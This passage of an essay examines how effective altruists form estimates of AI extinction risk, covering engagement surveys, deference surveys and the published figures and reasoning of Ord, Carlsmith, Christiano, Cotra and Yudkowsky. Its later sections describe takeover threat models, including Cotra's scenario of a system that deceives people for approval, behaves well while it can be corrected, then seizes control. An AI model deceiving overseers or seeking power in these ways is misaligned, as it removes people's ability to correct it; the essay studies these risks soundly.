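On longtermist causes, leaders differ from less engaged members in the same direction as highly engaged members do, but by more. The gap between leaders and highly engaged members is about six points, compared with nine between highly engaged and less engaged members. Some of the six-point gap may be chance, because there were only 25 leaders and their answers ranged from roughly 25% to 80%.

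The figures for "all members" also overrepresent highly engaged members. The averages imply that about 57% of respondents were highly engaged, while Moss's 2019 estimate of the movement's size suggests the true share is between a quarter and a half. Reweighting the answers to match lowers the share for longtermist causes only slightly, from 35% to between 32% and 34%, but it can't account for people who never take the survey.

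We have probability estimates from specialists and priorities from ordinary members, but not both from either group. Given the selection effect among specialists, it is reasonable to guess that ordinary members think extinction less likely than specialists do, but nobody has asked both groups the same question.

### Why the most engaged rate AI highest

Engagement and concern about AI could be linked for three obvious reasons. People may come to worry about AI as they spend time in the movement, those who remain unconvinced may drift away, or people who already worry may join and quickly become deeply involved. If members' estimates rise from 2% to 20% after years of talking to other effective altruists, those estimates may owe a lot to testimony, whereas if members already put the risk at 20% when they joined, being in the movement didn't change their estimates.

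A single survey can't distinguish the three explanations. Suppose 30 of 100 newcomers put AI first. A few years later, that share could have risen to 50% because 20 of the other 70 changed their minds, because 40 of them left, or because 40 people joined who already put AI first. Any one of these changes alone would produce the same survey result.

There is good evidence that many members change their minds about which cause to prioritise. The most cited figure comes from Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, in which 42% of the 1,944 people who answered the question said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they favoured when they joined. Of the switchers who described their old cause, 57% had started with global poverty. When asked to pick one broad area, a little over half of the switchers chose the long-term future and the reduction of catastrophic risks. Highly engaged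 members were more likely to have switched.

In the same wave, 55% of those who picked the long-term future had changed cause since joining. The other 45% apparently favoured something of the kind from the start and didn't need persuading. Among those who picked global poverty, 84% had never changed cause.

These answers rely on respondents' memories of what they thought years earlier, and they exclude everyone who had left the movement. For example, a supporter of malaria nets who left in 2017 because she was tired of hearing about AI would not have been surveyed in 2019, even if her views were unchanged.

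Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA priorities changed over time*, avoided the first weakness by comparing the same 184 people's answers in the 2015 and 2017 surveys. They matched respondents by scrambled email addresses to keep them anonymous. Between the surveys, 36 people raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 7 dropped it from that level. Poverty had a net loss of eight people. The shift toward AI is very unlikely to be due to chance, so at least some members did come to care more about it.

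We don't know what changed their minds. The survey had no question on engagement until 2019, so we can't tell whether the 36 were the people who had become more involved. Some may have read *Superintelligence*, and others may have noticed that people they admired were worried. They might also have grown more worried by watching AI improve, without any influence from the movement.

Hurford and Barnett also found that members who had joined by 2013 were more favourable to AI as a cause than later arrivals. Exposure to effective altruism may have persuaded them, but each year's recruits may also differ when they join. For example, newcomers cared less about poverty than veterans did in the 2015 survey but more in the 2017 survey, so veterans' views are a poor guide to what newcomers will think later.

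The evidence that unconvinced people leave is more scattered. In one survey wave, 18% of respondents said their interest in effective altruism had fallen over the past year, and 12% of those said the community's preferred causes didn't match their own. That is about 2% of all respondents in a year, but it could add up over several years, and people who had lost interest completely were the least likely to answer. One commenter on the 2020 results knew many people who had lost interest partly because of the community's turn towards the long-term future, which they saw as "motivated speculation". The "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only with AI safety suggests that people concerned about AI also leave, which would weaken the link between engagement and concern.

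Rethink Charity found in 2019 that the odds of making AI a top priority were two and a half times as high for members of LessWrong as for other respondents, after allowing for other characteristics. Many LessWrong members may have met the arguments about AI there, and so been worried already when they took up effective altruism. The survey's measure of engagement is also partly circular, because its highest level is described partly in terms of working for an effective altruist organisation. If fear of AI leads someone to take a job on AI safety at such an organisation, the job itself makes them count as highly engaged.

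The 2020 data suggest that time in the movement does little by itself to make people favour longtermist causes. Among people who had joined in the same year, the more engaged favoured these causes more, but among equally engaged people, longer-standing members differed little from newer ones. This is evidence against the idea that years of exposure slowly persuade everyone, but persuasion could still work quickly on people who get heavily involved, by going to the movement's conferences or reading its forum every day.

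My best reading of all this would give some weight to each explanation, with the clearest evidence for changes of mind.

Researchers would have to question the same people when they join and again every year or so to tell who changed their mind before becoming more involved and who did so only afterwards. Rethink Priorities' technical note *Engagement* warns that people may drop out of the movement and out of the survey at different rates, which alone can produce misleading results. Researchers would therefore have to keep questioning people who had left, who are hard to reach and have little reason to reply. They would also have to ask for a probability of extinction each time, because a member can move AI from fifth priority to first without thinking it any more likely to cause extinction.

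## Whom do effective altruists say they rely on?

A researcher can find out whose judgement effective altruists trust by asking them, which is faster than following them for years. Sam Clarke did this in October 2022 for AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Nobody seems to have asked effective altruists the same question about extinction. In another survey that month, 42 people, most of whom had found it through Astral Codex Ten, gave their probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. They weren't asked where they had got their figures.

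### The 2022 survey on timelines

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports answers from 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong. Respondents ranked the three sources they deferred to most, and they could name themselves. Clarke didn't ask why they trusted the people they chose.

Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had written a long report on AI timelines. Both answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI; the alignment researcher Paul Christiano; Eliezer Yudkowsky; and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Each of these four was named at least about twice as often as anyone below them.

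At most 91 people can have named Cotra. Given these ratios, at most 45 can have named Yudkowsky, and the same limit applies to each of the other three. At most about 22 can have named any one person outside the top group.

A simple count gives first and third choices equal weight, so Clarke also tried giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. The order changed a little, but the same two answers stayed well ahead of the same four people.

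Clarke also grouped people whose views depend on similar assumptions or arguments. Cotra, her report, Karnofsky and Christiano formed an "Open Philanthropy cluster", Yudkowsky and MIRI formed a "MIRI cluster", and Kokotajlo was in a group of his own. The Open Philanthropy cluster must have had at least about twice as many mentions as the MIRI cluster, because Cotra had at least twice as many as Yudkowsky, and Karnofsky and Christiano each had at least about twice as many as MIRI. A respondent who listed Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano was counted three times in the Open Philanthropy cluster.

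We don't know whether people take their estimates of extinction risk from the same sources as their dates for AGI. Someone could take a date from Cotra and a probability of extinction from Yudkowsky. If people did use the same sources for both, the Open Philanthropy cluster's lead would matter for extinction estimates, because MIRI staff gave much higher estimates than other specialists in Bensinger's 2021 survey. At the 2026 summit, people's expected dates for AGI were only weakly related to their risk estimates, so we can infer little about how worried people are from whose dates they trust.

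Clarke doesn't claim that these groups are the only sensible ones, and putting Kokotajlo in a separate group is debatable. Kokotajlo has recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing the numbers he disagreed with and getting a median date of about 2030. Another forum user disputes that his models build on hers. If Kokotajlo is right about his own work, respondents who named both him and Cotra were partly relying on the same model twice.

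Respondents gave less weight than Clarke expected to surveys of AI researchers and to Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. Clarke was pleased about both, arguing that many researchers answer such surveys inconsistently and that forecasting isn't their job. One commenter pointed out that Epoch, a research group that studies AI trends, had weighted its sources differently, giving more weight to Metaculus and to a team of forecasters called Samotsvety, and less to Cotra.

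The 91 respondents aren't a representative sample even of forum users, because anyone who saw Clarke's post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* could answer. The post, which linked to the survey, may also have influenced them. It gave three examples of how to talk clearly about deference. One speaker defers to Cotra "because she seems to have thought the most about it", and another uses the method from her report. No other forecaster appears in the examples. Some respondents with no strong preference may have written "Cotra" because they had just seen her name, though it's hard to believe that this alone doubled her count.

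### Do the views go back to ten people?

If the community's timelines all come from about ten people, as Clarke suspected, members could become too sure of a date because they keep hearing it from sources that seem separate. People who talk mostly to each other might also settle on similar dates for no good reason.

Some of the results fit this suspicion. Apart from "myself", the five most common answers were all individuals, and three of them belong to the same cluster. Clarke also suspected that some of the less popular sources were deferring to people in the main clusters. If so, the answers understate how much the community relies on a few people.

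Other results count against it. Clarke was surprised by how many different people respondents named, including some named only once, and by how many respondents said they relied on themselves.

The survey can't settle the question because it records only whom respondents say they rely on, not whom those sources rely on. Someone would have to ask each named source whom they rely on, then ask the people they name, and continue until no new names came up.

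One commenter on Clarke's first post had done something like this in 2018. More than a dozen people had told the commenter that AI would soon reach a certain milestone. When the commenter asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter talked to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, so the dozen or more opinions may have been largely one opinion repeated. AI reached the milestone about a year later, which shows that people who all repeat one source can still be right, but their number adds little to the evidence.

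### What "myself" can mean

Clarke admits that respondents may have drawn the line between deferring and thinking for themselves in different places. In one example from the first post, the speaker has spent 30 minutes putting her own numbers into the method from Cotra's report, and doesn't know whether she accepts its assumptions. She could reasonably have answered the survey with "myself", "Cotra" or the name of the report.

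A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the results thought they had probably answered "inside view", the forums' usual term for an independent impression, but couldn't remember doing so. They now considered that answer too generous, because they had only confusion, some disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions picked up from "hanging around a group of people". Cotra's date of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's five to seven years had shaped those intuitions, though the commenter would have given both forecasts less weight if seeing them for the first time.

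People in AI safety also have a motive to say they formed their own views. Clarke thought some respondents might have said they had an inside view because it is "cool" to have one. A commenter added that anonymity wouldn't remove this motive, since people may not want to admit even to themselves that they have no view of their own. The commenter suggested that the survey instead measured whom people "claim to defer to".

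In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Nanda, a researcher at Anthropic when the post appeared, describes the pressure on newcomers to form their own views. Nanda had heard that it was important to form an inside view and not just work on the problem because smarter people cared about it. Nanda found this "incredibly stressful" and almost gave up on joining the field. AI Safety USC, a student group, also wants participants in its course to develop their own views of the risk "as opposed to deferring to the views of others".

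In a forum discussion about whether effective altruists defer too much, one person argued that they may defer no more than other people and may just admit it more often, because the movement expects members to back up their claims and accepts "I'm relying on this person" as a way to do so. In other communities, people would say "I think X" without saying why.

Others in that discussion disagreed about how much members defer. One saw the high number of self-described longtermists as a sign of too much deference, because hard philosophical questions should produce a wide range of answers. Another thought that many effective altruists, like most people, still give their own beliefs too much weight. Neither offered data. I suspect members rely on others more than the survey suggests, because people are more likely to rely on someone without noticing than to name a source they don't rely on.

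### Accounts of forming a view on the danger itself

A few people have described whom they relied on for their views on the risk, rather than the date. One commenter on Clarke's first post read Yudkowsky's essays on rationality in 2014 and 2015. The commenter thought the argument that AI could be dangerous seemed to make sense, but was "mostly deferring" to Yudkowsky, having noticed how much smarter he was on these subjects. Another forum user published a ranking of various forecasts of existential risk from AI by how much weight to give them, with those by trusted individuals at the top.

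The fullest account comes from Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, a data scientist who helped organise effective altruism in Finland. She tried for several years to form an opinion on AI safety and felt she had failed. She had a master's degree in computer science and built AI systems for a living, yet for a long time she told people she didn't know enough about AI risk to have a view. Looking back, she thought she had been avoiding the question, because pleading ignorance meant she didn't have to disagree with a movement she liked.

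Meanwhile, other members were relying on her. One had become less worried about AI because she knew the subject and seemed unconcerned, but then remembered a mutual friend who also knew the subject and thought the risk was extremely important. Another member, with no technical background, was interested to hear that someone who worked in AI was so sceptical. Clarke's survey would probably not pick up this kind of influence. If many local groups have somebody like Hyvärinen, members' views may depend heavily on people unknown outside the group.

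In 2021 she decided to read until she understood why so many effective altruists were worried. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made her take the risk less seriously, partly because he suggests borrowing values from AI systems built by aliens in other universes. *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, convinced her that people could study the problem meaningfully, though it still seemed far from practical relevance. She then took an online course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, and noticed that she was playing a more "AI safety compatible" version of herself in discussions. That version's opinions changed, but her own intuitions did not.

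She also asked convinced friends what they had read before they were convinced. The most common answer was that they had started reading because they had always thought the subject was important. On the course she found three people who had worked in machine learning before they took up AI safety, and all three said *Superintelligence* had influenced them deeply. The course's designer, replying to her post, found neither book very persuasive. Hyvärinen's friends, at least, seem not to have been convinced mainly by deference or by years of argument.

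Hyvärinen was also afraid of what she might conclude. If AI risk turned out not to matter, effective altruists had made an enormous mistake, and she might have to leave a movement that was helping her to do good. She worried about what her friends would think, but when she asked them, they said they would still want her in the group, at least unless she started to work against AI safety. Other members may keep similar doubts to themselves. In a survey, people who go along with the majority for fear of losing friends could look the same as people who trust its judgement.

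At the end of her account, Hyvärinen still wanted to know where estimates of the likelihood of AI risk come from, but she had struggled to find any numbers. A member in her position can't adopt an expert's probability, because she hasn't seen one. She can pick up the general feeling that the danger is serious, but to give a percentage in a survey, she has to make up a number that fits that feeling.

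Her post, which she had written to explain why she had no settled opinion, became a source for others. A software engineer who was also struggling to form a view wrote that one of the biggest difficulties was finding out what machine learning experts think, and that her post had been very helpful.

A commenter on Clarke's first post described "anti-deference", in which effective altruists reject the views of experts who contradict the movement's main story about AI. For example, if the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that current methods can't produce AGI, people who don't take him seriously might expect AGI even sooner. The commenter gave no real cases of this, and Clarke's survey wouldn't have detected any, because respondents could only name people they agreed with or trusted.

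### What newcomers read

The names in Clarke's survey also appear on the movement's reading lists. Three months before the survey, Lizka (2022) collected seven pieces for EA Forum readers in *Intro to AI risk*. Cotra wrote two of them, Karnofsky wrote another two, and one came from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists.

The same writers appear in the movement's main introductory course. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introduction to Effective Altruism*, an older syllabus used by a group in Hungary, has one session on AI. Its main reading is a half-hour article from the news site Vox on why AI could threaten humanity. The optional readings are an essay by Cotra, one by Karnofsky and a long article from 80,000 Hours. In the previous session, participants read two essays by Karnofsky on how unusual the present period of history is. Participants are asked to read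 critically and think for themselves. The current version could reach many people, since the Centre's *Intro to effective altruism* advertises a community of more than 3,000 learners from over 50 countries.

Other lists draw on a wider group. *Emerging Technologies*, a set of readings on the EA Forum, relies on Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* and offers readers a free copy. *Risks from artificial intelligence (AI)*, from another introductory course, includes an article on what AI experts expect and a paper by the leading academics Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, among others. The *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, adapted from the course that Hyvärinen took, starts with an essay by Christiano, but the required reading for the same week includes one by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning who has no close ties to effective altruism.

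The lists have also changed over time. 80,000 Hours' *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* (2025) includes work by MacAskill, an argument by Ege Erdil that advanced AI is probably decades away, and *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors. Clarke's ranking is four years old, and respondents to a new survey might well rank different people at the top.

We can't tell whether survey respondents named Cotra and Karnofsky because they had found the two writers' work on reading lists. Respondents and the people who made the lists may instead have agreed that these two had written the clearest introductions.

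The lists make "myself" harder to interpret. A student who reads Cotra's essay, follows the argument and finds it convincing isn't deferring to Cotra by Clarke's definition, and could honestly say that she relies on her own judgement. If 100 students do the same, their independent impressions will all depend on Cotra's assumptions, and if one of those assumptions is wrong, all 100 students may be wrong.

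### Organisations and their main funder

Before the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum, the organisers asked invited leaders how far their organisation "ends up deferring" to Open Philanthropy when it sets priorities, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). The mean was 4.4, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The mean for deference to the Centre for Effective Altruism was 2.1.

These questions were in a separate anonymous questionnaire that only 23 of the 45 invited people filled in. Those invited included several Open Philanthropy staff, and it's unclear how they would have answered. If four of them took part and answered 7, the mean for the other 19 respondents was about 3.9, just below the midpoint.

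Funding probably explains much of the difference between the two ratings. Open Philanthropy funds many effective altruist organisations, and a charity that depends on its grants has good reason to work on what it wants to fund. Coefficient Giving (2025) says the funder has kept the same mission under its new name. When asked what mistakes the movement might be making, three of the leaders mentioned relying too much on this one funder or doing too little to find others.

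An organisation can therefore follow Open Philanthropy's priorities even if its staff disagree with Open Philanthropy about how dangerous AI is. A director who thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction might expand her AI programme because grants are available, and truthfully answer 6. Her staff might still become more worried if they take the funding as a sign of what well-informed people believe.

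## How did the people most relied on reach their figures?

The people whose judgement effective altruists trust on AI have published very different figures. Of the figures below, only Eliezer Yudkowsky's is a probability of human extinction.

| Who | Figure | What it is a probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years |
| Joseph Carlsmith, 2021 | 5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
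| Carlsmith, 2022 | Over 10% | The same |
| William MacAskill, 2022 | 3% | AI takeover this century |
| MacAskill, 2025 | 1–10% | Existential catastrophe from AI |
| Future Fund, 2022 | 15% | Extinction or a drastic loss of potential through losing control of AGI, if AGI arrives by 2070 |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 22% | AI takeover |
| Christiano, 2023 | 20% | Death of most humans within ten years of powerful AI |
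| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of powerful AI |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Close to 100% | Misaligned AI killing everyone |

The table leaves out Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, two of the most popular sources in Clarke's survey, because their best-known figures are estimates of when advanced AI will arrive.

### Ord and MacAskill

In *The Precipice*, Ord reaches his estimate of one in ten in two steps. He starts with what he takes to be the overall view of experts, that there is about a one in two chance of AI outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. He then argues that we shouldn't be shocked if such systems took over our future, given how hard it looks to align them with human values. He doesn't put a number on the second step, but it must be about one in five to give a total of one in ten.

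Ord therefore starts from testimony. He also calls a 2016 survey of AI researchers perhaps "the best window" on what people in the field really believe about the danger, and finds it remarkable that half of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-term outcome. So a reader who trusts both Ord and the survey is partly counting the same researchers twice. If the researchers answered carelessly, as Clarke suspects many do, the survey is a poor guide, and so is part of what Ord based his view on. The overlap is only partial because the one in five is Ord's own judgement.

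MacAskill gave his 3% in an endnote to his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. In the same note, he gave about a 30% chance to economic growth that keeps accelerating, which would almost certainly require very advanced AI. Adding the two suggests he saw roughly a one in three chance of such AI this century, and a one in eleven chance of takeover if it came. Both figures are lower than Ord's, and the second is proportionally further below.

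By 2025 MacAskill was giving a range. He put existential risk from AI at 1–10%, depending on what exactly one means, in a comment on Bensinger's post *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks he is more optimistic than some colleagues largely because he expects a slower acceleration. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years of progress in one year, while others expect ten or more. He puts the chance of a much larger jump at 10–20% and says he could change his mind completely. Despite his low figure for AI, he expects humanity to waste much of its future even if AI systems do what their makers want.

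### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, set out his reasoning in far more detail. He starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI system that plans ahead may try to gain it. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) breaks the danger into six claims about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith gives each claim a probability that assumes the earlier claims are true, so he can multiply the probabilities together.

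| Claim | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build, at a bearable cost, AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment: it is much harder to build versions that won't seek power in unintended ways than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
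| Damage: some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of harm | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until almost all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The claims about alignment and disempowerment lower the total the most. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build an AI that would never seek power. But developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and he thought training against visible power-seeking might help a lot. A system could pretend to be safe, but he wasn't sure how common that would be when developers were watching for it.

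On damage, he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings, but doubted countries would cooperate well enough to act on them. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. That is far short of everyone losing power to AI, so he thought humanity might still correct its mistake at that stage. He admitted he hadn't thought much about the last claim.

The six claims could all be true without anyone dying. If a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, Carlsmith's numbers imply a little over a 1% chance of extinction by this route.

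Carlsmith described the 5% as "highly-unstable". He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six claims, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Low and high values for every claim gave results from about 1% to 40%.

In May 2022 he added a note raising the estimate to more than 10%, without giving new credences for the separate claims. A change of mind about how soon advanced AI will arrive can't explain all of the increase. Setting feasibility to 100% raises the product only to 7.9%, and setting incentives to 100% as well raises it to 9.9%. He must also have become more worried about alignment or what would happen if it failed, or about catastrophes outside the six claims.

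In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, from November 2025, Carlsmith gives a "double-digit" probability that AI will destroy humanity's entire future. This estimate has no deadline and isn't limited to the six claims, so we can't tell whether his estimate had changed since 2022.

Carlsmith's original 5% estimate rested partly on other people's views. He didn't work out his own forecast for feasibility in the report, and said that the 65% drew on other research at Open Philanthropy and on "expert (and personal) opinion". He also warned that the people he talks to most about AI are "heavily selected" for being concerned about it, and he tried to allow for this in his numbers. The 5% is therefore closer to an all-things-considered view than to an independent impression.

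### Twelve reviewers, one argument

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains their comments and Carlsmith's replies. Most reviewers gave a probability for each of his six claims. The figures below are percentages.

| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
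|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| *Carlsmith* | *65* | *80* | *40* | *65* | *40* | *95* | *5* |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
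| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Two more reviewers don't fit the table. Nate Soares of MIRI merged several of the claims and reached an estimate above 77%. A second anonymous reviewer gave less than 0.001%, but may have misread the last claim. The median of all twelve estimates is about 3%, and the mean is about 17%.

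Small disagreements add up quickly when people multiply six numbers. Kokotajlo's credences multiply to 44%, more than a hundred times Garfinkel's product, yet on no single claim is Kokotajlo more than five times as confident. (His overall figure of 65% is higher than his product, presumably because he expects some catastrophes in which one of the claims is false.)

People can also agree on the total for opposite reasons. Wallace and the software engineer both gave 2%. Wallace, a philosopher of physics, doubted that anyone would build such systems by 2070, but thought the ones people did deploy would very probably do enormous damage. The engineer thought the systems were coming and that people would learn from early mistakes. If we assume the systems are certain to be feasible, Wallace's figure rises to 17%, but the engineer's rises only to 2.5%. Anyone who adopted the 2% would need to know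 whose estimate it was to update it sensibly as AI improves.

Thorstad's estimate of about one in five million is low mainly because he gave one in a thousand to the alignment claim and one in two hundred to permanent disempowerment. With Carlsmith's 40% for each, his total would have been 0.7%. In his review he asked for a better argument for instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of the idea supports a version strong enough for the argument to work. A gap in an argument is a good reason for doubt, but I don't think it justifies a probability as low as one in a thousand without positive grounds for thinking that alignment will be easy.

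Reviewers with higher estimates objected to the structure of Carlsmith's argument. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland complains that it may push Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers towards low estimates. Carlsmith lists what must happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, so each extra doubt lowers his estimate of the risk. One could instead list what must happen for humanity to be safe, such as researchers solving alignment, every leading company using the solution, and nobody stealing or copying a dangerous system. If each has an 80% chance, the chance that all three happen is 51%, and the risk is 49%. People are reluctant to give any claim a 99% chance, so whichever outcome they split into more steps tends to look unlikely.

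Carlsmith had anticipated part of this worry. He restated the argument with three claims and again got about 5%, though he conceded that he was by then used to thinking in terms of six. He also pointed out that some things do require many steps. Both replies are fair, but we can't tell from them how large the bias is.

Lifland later reused Carlsmith's six claims with a deadline of 2100 and his own probabilities, which gave 35%. By then he had read all the other reviews and found those by Soares and Kokotajlo the most compelling. His figure is only partly independent of Carlsmith's.

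In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report. They thought the first three claims more likely than Carlsmith did, at 80%, 90% and 58%, but the last three less likely, at 25% for damage, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe. Their overall figure was 1%, though the six numbers multiply to only 0.2%, because a group's typical answers to each part needn't multiply to its typical answer on the whole. Carlsmith moved his estimate only somewhat towards theirs. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how far to trust forecasters on such distant questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does.

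Some people worried that the report's readers would defer too much to a low number. In a comment under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum version of the report, Bensinger argued that readers anchor on the lowest figure in a published range. His example was an 80,000 Hours summary from 2017 that put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe within a century at 1–10%, though he believed most specialists put it higher.

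### One research team

Carlsmith, Cotra and Karnofsky were colleagues at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith writes that it set up a "Worldview Investigations" team to examine the beliefs behind its choice of causes, and that one early summary of the hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Cotra's 2020 report on timelines covered "soon", and Carlsmith's covered "bad". Karnofsky then summarised and extended much of the team's work in the essay series *Most Important Century*.

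Cotra estimated how much computation it might take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, using comparisons with the human brain, a human lifetime of learning and the whole of evolution. She then projected when somebody could afford that much computation. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Her report gives no probability of catastrophe. Karnofsky gave about a two in three chance of such AI by 2100. These forecasts can inform an estimate for a claim like Carlsmith's first one, but they don't address whether the AI would be dangerous.

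Cotra argued in a 2022 essay that the easiest route to such AI probably leads to takeover unless developers take specific countermeasures. In her scenario, developers train a system on many tasks by rewarding it when people approve of the results, and the system learns that deceiving people sometimes earns more approval than honesty. It behaves well while people can still correct it, and once many copies are at work, they take control. Cotra doesn't expect events to follow this story closely. Her "probably" applies only if nobody does anything specific to prevent takeover, so treating it as her overall forecast would overstate her pessimism.

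An effective altruist who takes her dates from Cotra, her probability of catastrophe from Carlsmith and her general picture from Karnofsky is relying on sources that aren't independent. The three used and commented on each other's work, so an error in Cotra's timelines could affect all of them. Carlsmith also thanks Christiano, Soares and Yudkowsky for comments on earlier stages of his report, although their very different estimates suggest that these exchanges hadn't led to a consensus. To its credit, the Open Philanthropy team tried to write so that people who didn't trust it could check the reasoning themselves.

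### Christiano's guesses

Christiano published several figures in 2023 because people kept confusing one with another. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* shows how they fit together. The 22% for takeover consists of 15% for AI systems that humans build and 7% for smarter systems that those AIs build later. The 20% for the death of most humans consists of 11% from takeover and 9% from other causes, such as more destructive wars. The 46% is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for those other deaths, and 15% for ruining the future in other ways, such as creating a permanent dystopia.

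He uses "most humans" to mean more than half, so even the 20% is not a probability of extinction. Like Greenblatt, he thinks humans could well survive a takeover. His figures also assume that people will try to prevent these outcomes. If nobody tried to avoid a takeover, he would raise his 15% probability of takeover by AI systems that humans build to about 50%.

Christiano calls his numbers best guesses, accurate to half a significant figure, and offers no calculation like Carlsmith's. He says he might answer 50% one day and 66% or 33% on another. Only the 15% figure has much to do with his job. He doesn't recommend deferring to that figure, and "definitely" doesn't recommend deferring to the others. Yet he was one of the six names people gave most often when Clarke asked whom they defer to on timelines.

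### What the funders published

In September 2022 the Future Fund, then a major effective altruist funder, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its mind about AI. It published its probabilities so that entrants knew which estimates they had to change. It put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100, and the chance of a catastrophe at 15% if AGI arrived by 2070.

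MacAskill and Aschenbrenner were among the five people who announced the prize, but their own published figures were lower than its 15%. MacAskill's endnote implies about a 9% chance of takeover if very advanced AI arrives, and Aschenbrenner's review implies about a 2% chance of a catastrophe if such AI is feasible. The questions differ slightly, but an effective altruist who took the 15% as MacAskill's own estimate would probably have been wrong.

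The fund's money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November, before the deadline for entries, so we don't know what the essays would have changed. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes and similar questions about the date of AGI and the risk from losing control of it. Several of the six winning essays argued for less concern. One put the chance that AI systems will learn to fake good behaviour by default below 1%, and another took low interest rates as a sign that investors don't expect AI to transform the economy soon. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published a revised credence afterwards, so we don't know how much the essays changed its staff's estimates, if at all.

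### The case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky reaches his near-certainty by arguing that a superhuman AI would kill everyone by default, not by multiplying probabilities. He lists many separate difficulties in preventing this, any of which could be fatal. He recalls that his credence was "around the 50% range" in the early 2010s. By 2022 he was writing that the most humanity could hope for was to "die with dignity". He and Soares made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

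Even people who share much of his worry find this confidence hard to follow. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises. MacAskill accepts that current safety work may be insufficient, but doesn't see how anyone can be so sure, since researchers may also get extra time and help from AI systems. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander says MIRI has "moral clarity", while most people in AI safety, himself included, are "uncertain and confused".

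Garfinkel, the reviewer who gave Carlsmith's argument 0.4%, asked whether Yudkowsky's record of predictions justifies deferring to him. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, worried that newcomers were more frightened than they needed to be because they trusted one very visible person. Garfinkel's own credence in existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century was in the low to middle single digits. His main examples are these:

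- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and cause extinction by default.
- In 2001 he apparently believed that his own small team would build an AI surpassing humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a small group with a few deep insights and little computing power to build an AI that could rapidly improve itself. Progress since then has needed huge amounts of computing power and data.
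- In the early 2010s he put the risk at about 50%, using arguments that Garfinkel thinks had large gaps, such as the assumption that AI would improve extremely suddenly.

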